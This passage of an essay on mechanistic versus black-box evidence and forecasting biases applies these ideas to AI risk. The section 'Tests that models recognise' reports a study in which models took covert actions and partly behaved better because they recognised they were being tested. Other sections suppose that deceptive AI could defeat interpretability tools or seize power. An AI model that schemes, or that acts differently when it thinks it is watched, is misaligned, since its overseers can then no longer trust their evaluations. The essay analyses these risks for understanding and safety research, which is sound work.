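Steinhardt applies this to how networks behave in situations that their training didn't settle. He rates that behaviour at about 8 on a scale from 0 (completely random) to 10 (exactly what the developers intended). He thinks a network that is good at a task will extrapolate in one of a fairly small number of reasonable ways. For instance, a network trained only on American images will probably treat a French street sign as a similar American one, or ignore the text. If "do what people want" is one of only a few natural extrapolations from training,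 developers need much less extra information to steer a system towards it.

A reader replied that the phage group already knew a lot about complex organisms, so it knew what it was looking for. The reader compared AI researchers to aliens who study the bacterium *E. coli* to learn about the intelligent beings on Earth, whom they have never met. The aliens might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two.

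Steinhardt himself thinks findings generalise because of some mechanism, though people often see it only in hindsight. This fits the premise that a regularity lasts only as long as its mechanism, but weakens it as an objection to black-box evidence, because a regularity can be reliable even if nobody knows why. If a regularity has survived several big changes, that is a reason to expect it to survive the next. It isn't a strong reason if the next change is of a different kind, and people need at least a rough idea of what produces the regularity to judge whether it is.

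### What understanding is worth

In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, Wentworth compares finding the gears of a system to buying equipment. A person can solve a maze by trying paths and backing out of dead ends, or they can first look for a long chain of walls with a single gap. Any route from one side of the chain to the other must pass through that gap. If finding the chain takes 20 minutes and cuts the time per route from 7 minutes to 2, the search saves 5 minutes a route, so it saves time overall only for someone who needs more than four routes.

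He makes the same comparison for a company that refinances car loans. It could test hundreds of adverts and keep the ones that work, or study credit records to learn what borrowers are like. Testing is cheaper and pays off sooner. But if the company starts advertising somewhere else, different adverts will do well and it will have to test again, whereas what it learned about borrowers will probably still be true. AI companies replace their models often, so a fact about training that held for every model would stay useful after each replacement.

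Wentworth's experimental example is a 2019 study in which Maxime Derex and three colleagues gave French students a wheel with four spokes and a weight on each spoke. The students could slide the weights in or out to make the wheel roll down a track faster. They worked in chains of five. Each student had five tries, and everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. The average speed on the last try rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, and the maximum possible was about 154. After their tries, the students looked at ten pairs of new wheels and predicted which of each pair would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5, so the students' ability to predict had not improved even though the wheels had improved a lot.

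Another team suspected that the quiz was flawed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that every question offered "no difference" as an answer, and it was always wrong. Students would have lost marks just by assuming that each answer would be right about equally often. The team rebuilt the wheel and wrote a longer quiz without that option. This time, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed. The result fit the team's existing belief that reasoning drives technological progress, but their complaint about the quiz is fair. An outside commentator also told Scientific American that the original students had some understanding, even if it was imperfect, because they hadn't adjusted the weights at random.

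The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the claim that people can optimise something without learning to predict it. It also didn't test whether understanding carries over to new systems, because the students optimised only one wheel. Wentworth predicts that they would learn more about how the wheel works if they had to find good settings for many different wheels and ramps.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested the premise more directly. They used data on how people value gambles, such as the sure sum someone would accept in place of a 50% chance of $100. They compared two economic models of how people weigh outcomes and probabilities with two machine-learning methods that could fit almost any pattern. The machine-learning methods predicted better when trained and tested on data from the same group of people, but the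 economic models did better when trained on one group and tested on another, mainly because they made fewer very large errors.

The economic models' structure helped with new gambles but not with new people. The two kinds of model did about equally well when both groups had faced the same gambles, and the economic models' lead grew when the groups had faced entirely different ones. The economic models also don't describe anything inside a person's head that someone could check, so they are less clearly gears-level than a model of a gearbox. Still, the premise predicts this pattern, and people who worry about AI mostly worry about systems facing situations that their training didn't include.

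### Models with a part missing

Details missing from a model are likely to start mattering under new conditions. Someone who has seen inside a gearbox will predict that adding a motor only makes the wheel turn faster, but at a high enough speed the teeth will break. Their model is correct about how the gears turn each other, but it leaves out the strength of the metal, which never mattered when people turned the crank by hand.

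The second half of the wheel experiment also shows that a correct but incomplete explanation can make people worse at noticing what it leaves out. In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of the wheel and pass it on. The wheel's speed depends on two factors: how close the weights are to the axle, and where the centre of mass is. Most of the theories that students passed on covered only one of these or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor did better on quiz questions about it and worse on questions about the other. This seems to be partly because they tried only the kinds of wheel their theory recommended, and so never saw the other factor's effect. Overall, the wheels improved no faster than in the chains without theories.

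Economists who followed Lucas's advice ran into the problem of missing parts. They built models in which the behaviour of the whole economy follows from the decisions of households and firms. The parameters describe features such as people's tastes and the technology of production, so they should stay the same when policy changes. In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Hurtado fitted a standard model of this type to successive 20-year stretches of American data from 1948 to 2011. Most of the parameters drifted, even the share of capital in production.

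He then asked what a policymaker in the early 1970s would have learned from such a model. Much like the old Phillips curve, it would have shown a worthwhile tradeoff between inflation and output, then a worse one after the policymaker had acted on it. This is probably because the model leaves out or misdescribes something. For example, other researchers found that the parameters of a model with one typical household drift if the real economy contains rich and poor households that policy affects differently. So a model can have gears, even approximately the right ones, and still fail in the same way as the black box it replaced.

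### Costs and wrong mechanisms

Even if a correct model would be very valuable, building it may take more effort than people can spare. In *When Gears Go Wrong*, a short talk given partly as devil's advocate, mr-hire said that gears-level models are usually a waste of effort outside a person's main field and the most important problems they are working on. He thought people could get about 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort by learning what kinds of problem a model applies to and what kinds of answer it gives, then asking or hiring someone when they need the details. Ben Pace, who was in the audience, replied that models take less effort to build once a person has learned a few core ideas that apply in many fields.

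This objection applies to most politicians, journalists and voters, who will have to rely on other people's models as testimony. It doesn't excuse people who work on AI alignment, since alignment is their main field.

People can also work to find a mechanism and get the wrong one. Cassava, or manioc, is a root crop that can poison people with cyanide. In South America, people traditionally prepared it in several slow steps that had no apparent purpose. In Wentworth's telling, the Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the steps, and people who ate it for years developed illnesses that were hard to trace to it. This often-repeated story may have been simplified in the retelling, but there is more recent evidence that shortcuts are dangerous. *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, by Banea, Poulter and Rosling, examines a region with cases of konzo,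 a disease that paralyses the legs. Women there cut the soaking to one night when they were in a hurry to sell the crop, while women in a neighbouring region without konzo always soaked it for four nights.

*Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* reports that boiling, baking or frying fresh roots usually leaves at least half of the cyanide, probably because heat disables the plant enzymes that would otherwise break the poison down. A cook who followed the soaking tradition without understanding it was therefore safer than a newcomer who reasoned from a plausible mechanism that thorough cooking would make soaking unnecessary.

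The cyanide model is much better, but it is also incomplete. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes outbreaks in three countries in which people of the same ethnic group, living only 5 km from the victims, had almost no konzo. They ate more protein, from fish or forest animals. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* also gives nutrition a prominent role. Even so, knowing about the cyanide lets people do things that the tradition never could, such as testing a new recipe or a single meal for cyanide. *CRISPR-Cas9-mediated knockout of CYP79D1 and CYP79D2 in cassava attenuates toxic cyanogen production* reports that disabling two of the plant's genes reduced its production of the toxins.

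Doctors made a more harmful mistake when they relied on a better-supported mechanism. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Doctors thought that suppressing these beats would make sudden death less likely, and several drugs did suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether patients who took the drugs lived longer. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, and randomly assigned each one to a drug or a placebo.

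The investigators stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. According to the final count in NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died after an average of 10 months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo.

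The mechanism was that the drugs reduced extra heartbeats and that fewer extra beats led to longer life. The first step was well tested, but nobody had tested the second in a trial like this. The trial gave black-box evidence that the drugs were killing people. That was enough for the investigators to stop using them, although they still didn't know how the drugs caused the deaths when they published the final results.

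CAST is a strong reason to distrust a mechanism that nobody has checked against outcomes, but it doesn't offer an alternative for advanced AI. The trial worked by letting the bad outcome happen to some patients and counting the deaths, which nobody can do with a catastrophe. The practical lesson for AI is to test each step of a proposed mechanism separately where possible, and to be least confident about the untested steps.

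### Tests that models recognise

The closest thing AI developers have to a trial is a behavioural test, in which they put a model in an artificial situation and see what it does. This works best if the model behaves as it would anywhere else. Current language models can sometimes recognise a test, which makes them more like Lucas's sellers, who respond to what they think the government is doing, than like the gearbox and the wheel, which can't respond to being tested.

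Apollo Research studied this problem with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers looked for early signs of scheming, which means covertly pursuing misaligned goals. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. In a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

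The rate at which the models remarked that they might be in a test also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. When the researchers inserted remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" into the models' written reasoning, or removed them, the rate of covert actions changed. So some of the improvement probably came from models recognising the test. The recorded remarks seem too rare to explain most of it, since they rose by 2.2 percentage points for o3 while covert actions fell by 12.6. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and nobody knows how often this happens. Both Apollo Research and OpenAI warn that growing awareness of tests complicates the results.

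Awareness rose much more in a separate, experimental training run at OpenAI, from 2% to 20.6%. That run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no training against scheming. If this is typical, developers will unintentionally produce models that recognise tests just by making them more capable.

An invented example shows how this weakens a test. Suppose that a sound model passes a set of tests 95% of the time, and a scheming model that doesn't recognise them passes 20% of the time. A pass then favours soundness by a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. Now suppose that the scheming model recognises the tests one time in five, and then passes as often as a sound model would. Its overall pass rate is

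0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.35

and the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.35, or about 2.7. If it recognises them four times in five, it passes 80% of the time and the ratio is about 1.2. The testers would see excellent results and learn almost nothing from them. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the model would recognise those too. A failed test would still be informative.

### Looking inside the network

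Interpretability research tries to avoid this problem by studying what happens inside a network. Researchers look for meaningful patterns in the many values a network computes between its input and its output. They can then change a pattern to see whether the output changes as they predicted. In *Gears vs Behavior*, Wentworth calls information about a system's insides a "side channel" for testing a model of it. Such information is especially useful when the behaviour that would settle the question is rare, dangerous or easy for the system to hide.

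Editing a model's written reasoning, as the 2025 study did, can reveal part of the mechanism. The study showed that a remark about being tested, one step in the reasoning, affects what the model does next. But the model also produces the written reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that its results depend on being able to read and trust that reasoning. If the reasoning left out the considerations that drove the model's choice, this method would miss them.

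The 2026 experiments in *Transformers learn factored representations* showed that researchers can predict how a network trained on artificial data arranges its intermediate values. The experiments didn't investigate what a network aims at. To test the model of AI risk from the beginning of this discussion, researchers would have to find where a large network represents its training score and where it represents what that score was meant to measure, then show which of the two guides its choices. Neither the study of written reasoning nor the experiments with artificial data comes close to this.

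Steinhardt has high hopes for interpretability. He agrees that developers can't rule out deception by supervising a system's outputs. But he thinks that a network has only a few natural ways to extrapolate from its training, and that a modest amount of information about its internals could therefore show which one it has learned. He expected this to require better tools than existed when he wrote, but he thought they were within reach.

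A common objection is that a deceptive AI much smarter than humans might rearrange its internal representations to defeat interpretability tools. Steinhardt accepts this, and thinks that anyone who already had such a system would be in deep trouble whatever they measured. He thinks researchers should use the tools earlier, to steer training away from ever producing one. They would study the insides of systems too weak to hide them, then rely on what they learned when training stronger ones. Looking inside gives researchers better evidence than behaviour alone, but that evidence is about today's systems, so they still have to judge whether it will carry over to later ones.

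## Why detailed stories are mistaken for models

An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe has several steps, and any of them can fail. Suppose there are eight, and each has a 90% chance of holding, regardless of the others. The chance that all eight hold is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Someone who finds every step convincing should still expect the argument to fail somewhere.

That figure depends on the steps being independent. In general, the probability of the whole story is the first step's probability times the second's given the first, times the third's given the first two, and so on. In a gears-level model, many of the later probabilities are close to 1 because the parts constrain one another. An observer who is 90% sure which way the first gear in an open box turns can be almost as sure about all the others. If seven more details each follow from the earlier ones with 99% certainty, the chance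 that all eight are right is 0.9 × 0.99⁷, or about 84%.

A story can contain as many details as a model, but if those details don't follow from one another, each one is another way for the story to be wrong. Yet people often find a story more believable when it has more details.

### Details that make a forecast seem likelier

Under the conjunction rule of probability, two claims can't be more likely to both be true than either one is to be true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old woman who studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose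 the second.

In another group of students, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable when the shorter statement said that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was active in the feminist movement. The researchers added this wording in case students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. When another group chose which statement to bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% chose the longer one. Training helped somewhat. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error when they rated the two original statements.

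Some psychologists blame part of the effect on the word "probable", which can also mean something like "plausible". People make the error much less often when they are asked how many people in a group fit each description. But misunderstanding doesn't easily explain the answers that 103 hospital doctors gave to similar problems. One problem concerned a patient with a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked a common symptom and a rare one together as more likely than the rare one alone. The researchers asked 62 of the doctors how they had read the question, and 60 said they had understood that the patient might have other symptoms too.

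In a story about AI, one event usually causes the next, and a causal link seems to make the error more tempting. In one group of students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, the error rate fell to 29%. A motive can have the same effect. Students ranked possible findings about a suspect under police investigation by likelihood. 23% ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict, but 50% did when the possibility was that he had killed the employee to stop the employee talking to the police.

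Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts. In 1982, some students estimated the probability that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. Others estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The geometric means of their estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, did a similar exercise. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave a 0.47% chance that this would happen and that Russia would invade Poland.

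Each forecaster saw only one version, so, as *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody could have read the shorter forecast as ruling out an invasion. The post asks readers to consider how many details their favourite futurist adds to predictions.

The two groups' averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. Someone who hadn't thought of earthquakes as a cause of floods could reasonably raise their estimate for a flood caused by one, as long as they raised their estimate for floods of every kind at least as much. Similarly, a scenario about AI can teach a sceptic about a danger they had overlooked. That may justify a higher credence in catastrophe, but catastrophe of any kind must remain more probable than the particular scenario.

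Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. Suppose an analyst thinks an invasion has a 2% chance, and would lead to a break in relations 20% of the time. The chance of both is 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.4%. But if the analyst starts from 20% and adjusts downwards too little, the answer will be much too high. Readers can make the same mistake at every step of a long scenario, because each event looks likely once they have accepted the one before it.

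The researchers still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities. For example, a lawyer who guesses at an unknown motive may make the case more coherent, but the added detail can only make it less probable.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

People also become more confident in an outcome after they explain how it could happen. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe an early demonstration from 1977, in which participants read psychiatric patients' case histories and wrote explanations for something a patient might have done later, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Although participants knew the event was hypothetical, those who had explained it thought it was more likely. In another experiment,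 explaining a theory made people more confident in it, and the effect was still present a week later.

Imagining an outcome may make it seem more likely even without an explanation. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did, and explaining the result as well made no further difference. The effect was less consistent in a second experiment. Students who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

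The psychologist Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). Koehler argues that people who explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true and then judge how well it accounts for the evidence, neglecting the alternatives as they do so. In a later paper on explanation, Tešić and Hahn also describe the rise in confidence as a consistent finding.

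This amounts to estimating only half of a likelihood ratio. Someone who imagines AI systems that behave well until they are powerful enough to misbehave may count the good behaviour of present systems as support, without asking how likely that behaviour would be if the systems were safe.

People who build models of AI risk are exposed to this effect. They may spend years working out how a catastrophe could happen, and each time they have to suppose that it does. The effect should also apply to engineers who spend years working out how a safety method could succeed. This is a reason to give less weight to how convincing their scenarios seem to them, though not a reason to think that either group is wrong.

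Hirt and Markman tested a remedy in three experiments, asking some participants to explain one outcome and others to explain two. Explaining a second outcome made people's judgements less biased. In the first two experiments, this worked even when the second outcome wasn't the opposite of the first. It seems to have prompted people to think of still more possibilities. The third experiment showed that the remedy works only if the second outcome seems plausible. So a researcher who has modelled a catastrophe would probably benefit from also modelling a plausible future without one.

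### Scenarios that add up to 158%

Considering more possibilities can cause trouble too. Some consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wider range of futures than usual and build a full story of how each might come about. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from political experts, tried the technique on some of them and reported the results in a 2005 book.

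In one exercise, at around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, experts estimated how likely Canada was to break up. Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. The experts then considered more specific scenarios, which combined factors such as election results, the referendum, economic downturns and the level of acrimony. The probabilities now added up to 1.58 on average. To take an invented example, an expert who gives a break-up a 10% chance might then consider five ways it could happen, find each fairly plausible and give each 5%. The total is now 25%, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

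Tetlock had divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise their probabilities reached a total of 2.09. According to Econlib (2006), the foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, because hedgehogs scoffed at strange possibilities. Both this exercise, on Canada, and a similar one on the Japanese economy also led people to raise their probabilities for things that didn't happen. Collins reports that even after the probabilities were adjusted to add up to 1, the foxes' forecasts were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs'.

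Canada and Japan are only two cases, so they are weak evidence about how scenarios affect accuracy. If Canada had broken up, the higher probabilities for a break-up would have looked more accurate. But when the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 158%, at least one of them must be too high, whatever happens.

Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, attributes the appeal of rich narratives to substitution, in which people replace the hard question of whether a forecast is accurate with the easier one of whether it makes an interesting story. He still recommends scenarios for looking back at past events, because imagining how events could have gone differently helps people remember how uncertain they were beforehand.

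### Whether asking for a mechanism reduces overconfidence

The evidence so far makes gears-level models look risky, since building one involves imagining and explaining. But a different kind of explanation can make people less confident in their understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday objects, such as toilets and combination locks, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth. When people had to explain in detail how such an object works, they discovered gaps and lowered their ratings of their own understanding.

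So in the studies that Koehler reviewed, explaining made people more confident, but here it made them less confident in their own understanding. The tasks differ in how easily a person can notice that an explanation has failed. Almost any motive can explain why a patient might have contributed to the Peace Corps. An explanation of a lock has to show why the lock opens for the right combination and stays shut for the others, and most people get stuck before then. If this difference explains the results, asking for a mechanism will help only when a bad answer is easy to recognise. "The AI will deceive its developers because deception helps it reach its goals" is more like the explanation of the patient. It becomes more like the explanation of the lock if the speaker has to say what in training would produce the goal, and how the system would learn that anyone was watching.

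Fernbach and colleagues (2013) extended the idea to politics. In three studies, people who had to explain how a policy would work came to think they understood it less well, and their opinions became more moderate. They also became less likely to donate to groups that campaigned on the issue. Listing reasons for their opinion didn't have these effects. Later researchers tried to replicate the moderation of opinions and failed, so it isn't safe to assume that people who discover they can't explain AI risk, or why AI will be safe, will change their minds.

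Even someone who can give a complete explanation may be too confident in the conclusion. In Tetlock's research, Collins notes, experts almost always calculated the odds of an event as if their own understanding of the world were correct. They should also have allowed for being wrong:

P(event) = P(event if the model is right) × P(model is right) + P(event if the model is wrong) × P(model is wrong)

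Suppose a model of AI training implies a 90% chance of catastrophe. Its author thinks there is a 40% chance that the model is right, and would give catastrophe a 10% chance if it is wrong. The author's overall credence should be 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. Only the 90% comes from the model. To estimate the 40%, the author needs black-box evidence, such as how often similar models have been right.

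### Splitting a claim into too many stages

A staged estimate seems like a good defence against all of this. The forecaster lists the steps that lead to an outcome, gives each a probability and multiplies the probabilities. For AI risk, the steps might be that developers can build very capable systems, that they choose to, that the systems pursue unintended aims, that the systems gain power over people, and that nobody stops them. Listing the steps makes it obvious that a long story requires many things to happen. It also shows people who disagree exactly which steps they disagree about.

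But the method can make almost anything look improbable. If a sceptic splits a claim into ten stages and gives each 60%, the result is 0.6%. If each should have had 80%, the right answer was about 11%, so a seemingly modest error at each stage has made the final answer about 18 times too small. People who are reluctant to give anything more than 80% or 90% will get a lower answer just by adding stages, even if the new ones are almost certain.

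Treating stages as independent is another way to go wrong. Suppose that alignment is either hard or easy, and a forecaster thinks the two are equally likely. If it is hard, each of the five steps above has a 90% chance. If it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Taken one at a time, every step has an average chance of 60%, and multiplying gives

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

The right calculation takes each case separately:

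0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.30

The second answer is almost four times the first. If the early steps happen, that is strong evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the later steps more likely. A forecaster judging the fifth step has to imagine a world where the first four have already happened, and can easily slip back into judging the step from the present.

The list may also cover only one route. A forecaster might conclude that an AI system has a 5% chance of seizing power by deceiving its developers, and stop there. If there is a separate 5% chance that a system does it without needing deception, the total is almost 10%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios favour outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Their example is a careful plan, which succeeds through a series of likely steps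 but can fail through many separate accidents, none of which seems likely.

This also means that the same arithmetic can support opposite conclusions. One person might argue that catastrophe is improbable because eight things all have to go wrong, and another that safety is improbable because eight precautions all have to work. If the steps are independent and each has a 90% probability, the calculation gives 43% for either outcome. To decide which description is right, people need more than the calculation. They need a model of how the steps connect, including, for example, whether one working precaution is enough to prevent the harm or a single failure is enough to cause it.

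Correcting one of these errors can lead to another. A forecaster who worries about missing routes may list a dozen, find each plausible and end up with a total like the one for Canada. It seems sensible to estimate the whole claim directly as well as in stages. If the two estimates are far apart, at least one is wrong, and the forecaster can look for the stage that causes the gap.

### Arguments selected for being persuasive

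Some people distrust arguments for AI risk, even when they can't find a faulty step, because of how the arguments reached them. Many clever people have spent years looking for ways to convince others that advanced AI is dangerous, repeating the arguments that persuade people and dropping the rest. The arguments a newcomer hears have therefore been selected for persuasiveness, and would probably sound convincing even if the conclusion were false.

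Suppose, using invented numbers, that if AI is very dangerous, somebody is certain to have come up with an argument that a newcomer can't refute. If it isn't, there is still an 80% chance that so much effort would have produced one. Hearing such an argument then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, so a newcomer who began with a credence of 10% should move only to about 12%.

This is a good reason not to treat an argument as proven just because one can't answer it, and it applies to reassuring arguments as well as alarming ones. AI companies and their investors have a strong incentive to look for reassuring arguments and repeat the best ones. A newcomer who discounts only the alarming arguments will be biased by the selection of reassuring ones.

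The objection is also weaker against arguments that a person can check one step at a time. Competition favours steps that sound right, but sounding right doesn't help a step pass a new experiment. If a model implies that training will produce a particular internal structure and researchers then find it, the discovery is evidence for the model regardless of how the model became popular. This evidence is strongest when researchers state the prediction before anyone knows the result, because people choose which experiments to publicise. The objection still applies in full to steps that nobody can test yet, which include most claims about what a much more capable system would do.

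### The case of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, obviously raises these worries. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. The systems automate coding early in 2027 and are far more capable than people by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, they wipe out humanity. The scenario also includes politicians' decisions, spies and conversations inside the company. If all these details were taken as forecasts, the chance of every one coming true would be practically zero.

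The authors didn't expect every detail of the scenario to come true, so it is fairer to judge it by its main trajectory. When they later graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they put the figure at "more like 75%". Events that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace, and 32 months at 75%.

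The authors therefore misjudged the speed of progress, but they were much closer than someone who expected AI to stall. However, they graded their own predictions, and the grades mostly cover the early part of the story. Someone who simply extrapolated existing trends might also have predicted fast progress in 2025. The grades are also little evidence about whether later systems will have dangerous aims, because someone who expects those systems to be safe could have predicted the same pace.

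Valentine's three tests help separate the parts of the scenario that work like a model from those that are only a story. The central mechanism is a loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. With a lower figure for how much AI speeds up research, later systems have to arrive later. Someone who forgot one of those dates could roughly work it out from the starting point and the speed-up. By contrast, a politician in the story could make a different decision in a given month while everything before it stayed the same, and a reader who forgot the decision couldn't recover it from the rest.

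The slower pace lets us apply the remaining test, which is what else people learn when a prediction fails. If the forecast depends on the loop, the authors should be able to trace the shortfall to some part of it. For example, AI may have sped up coding less than they expected, or faster coding may have done less for research overall. These explanations lead to different predictions about the next few years, since only the second implies that research would stay slow even with better coding systems. If the authors could only move every date back by the same proportion, the loop would add very little to a forecast that anyone could make by extrapolating from past progress.

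## Base rates and the forecasts built on them

One way to resist a persuasive story is to set its details aside and count how often similar things have happened. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel developing a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the team would need to complete a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

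Kahneman then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% had given up. He couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how this team compared with the others, the expert said it was slightly below average. The team carried on as before and finished about eight years later.

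Kahneman and Dan Lovallo tell this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argue that people tend to treat each problem as unique, and so forecast from their plans and neglect the statistics of the past. The expert had presumably written down an optimistic number too, although he knew the record. A plan lists the steps that lead to success but leaves out the illnesses, quarrels and changes of minister that will cause delays, because nobody can foresee which of them will happen. The record of earlier projects includes the effects of such events, even if nobody can name them.

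This is only one case, and people retell it because it turned out so neatly. But the same error, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, is common in large projects. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a study of many public and private projects, which often overpromised and underdelivered even as management tools improved. Famous examples include Wembley Stadium and the Boeing 787.

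*From Nobel Prize to project management* recommends reference class forecasting as a remedy, and the American Planning Association encourages planners to use it alongside their traditional methods. In an invented example, a city's engineers expect a tram line to cost £100 million. Of 20 earlier tram lines, ten went over budget by at least 30%, and four of those by more than 60%. The city should therefore expect to pay about £130 million. If it wants an 80% chance of staying within budget, it should set aside £160 million.

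The city can do this because it has 20 finished tram lines and knows what each cost. It will also find out within a few years whether its forecast was accurate. Someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has no past cases to count, and can't test the method by waiting for one to happen.

### Seventy years without general AI

There is a way to get a number even for something that has never happened. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a person who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, and asked how likely this person should think it is to rise tomorrow. His answer, the rule of succession, starts by treating every possible success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

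1 / (*n* + 2)

and the chance that at least one of the next *m* attempts succeeds is

1 − (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If every year since then counts as a failed attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), there have been 70 failures. The chance of success in the next ten years is then 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

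Someone might object that the early decades hardly count, because researchers lacked the methods and computers that today's systems depend on. Starting instead in 2012, when deep neural networks began their rise, leaves 14 failures and makes the chance 1 − 15/25, or 40%. Both forecasters use the same rule and agree about what has happened, but the second answer is more than three times the first because they disagree about which years were real attempts.

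Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to improve on this calculation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. With data up to 2020, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But Davidson noticed that in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on how long an attempt lasts. It is 83% if each attempt takes two years and 99% if each takes a month.

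Davidson replaced the initial 50% with a lower figure, the first-trial probability. If that probability is 1/*N* and the forecaster keeps Laplace's one imaginary success, then after *n* failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1 / (*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2.

To choose *N*, Davidson turned to reference classes. One was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists 11 examples from science and technology, with a median completion time of 75 years. Another was technologies that transform work and society, which are rare. He settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. That gives

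1 − 363/379 ≈ 4%

for the chance of AGI by 2036, given the 64 failed years up to 2020.

With such a low starting value, the choice of start date hardly matters. The ten-year forecasts of 12% and 40% become 2.6% and 3.1%. But the forecast now depends heavily on *N*. For someone who counts from 1956, raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the ten-year forecast from about 0.9% to 5.6%. Davidson calls all his arguments for the range fairly weak. His list of 11 examples is also flawed because it leaves out projects that nobody completed.

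He also tried counting attempts by the number of years researchers had worked, or by the computing power they used. He expected both to grow quickly, so these counts put more attempts in the years before 2036 and raised his central forecast to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. He then combined the versions, using weights he set by intuition, and reached a central estimate of 8% by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

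A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, thought it made no sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial", let alone give it a probability. Davidson knew that research isn't really a series of independent attempts, but he argued that this didn't matter much because his result depends on his inputs rather than on that assumption. He is probably right, but then the result is no more reliable than those inputs.

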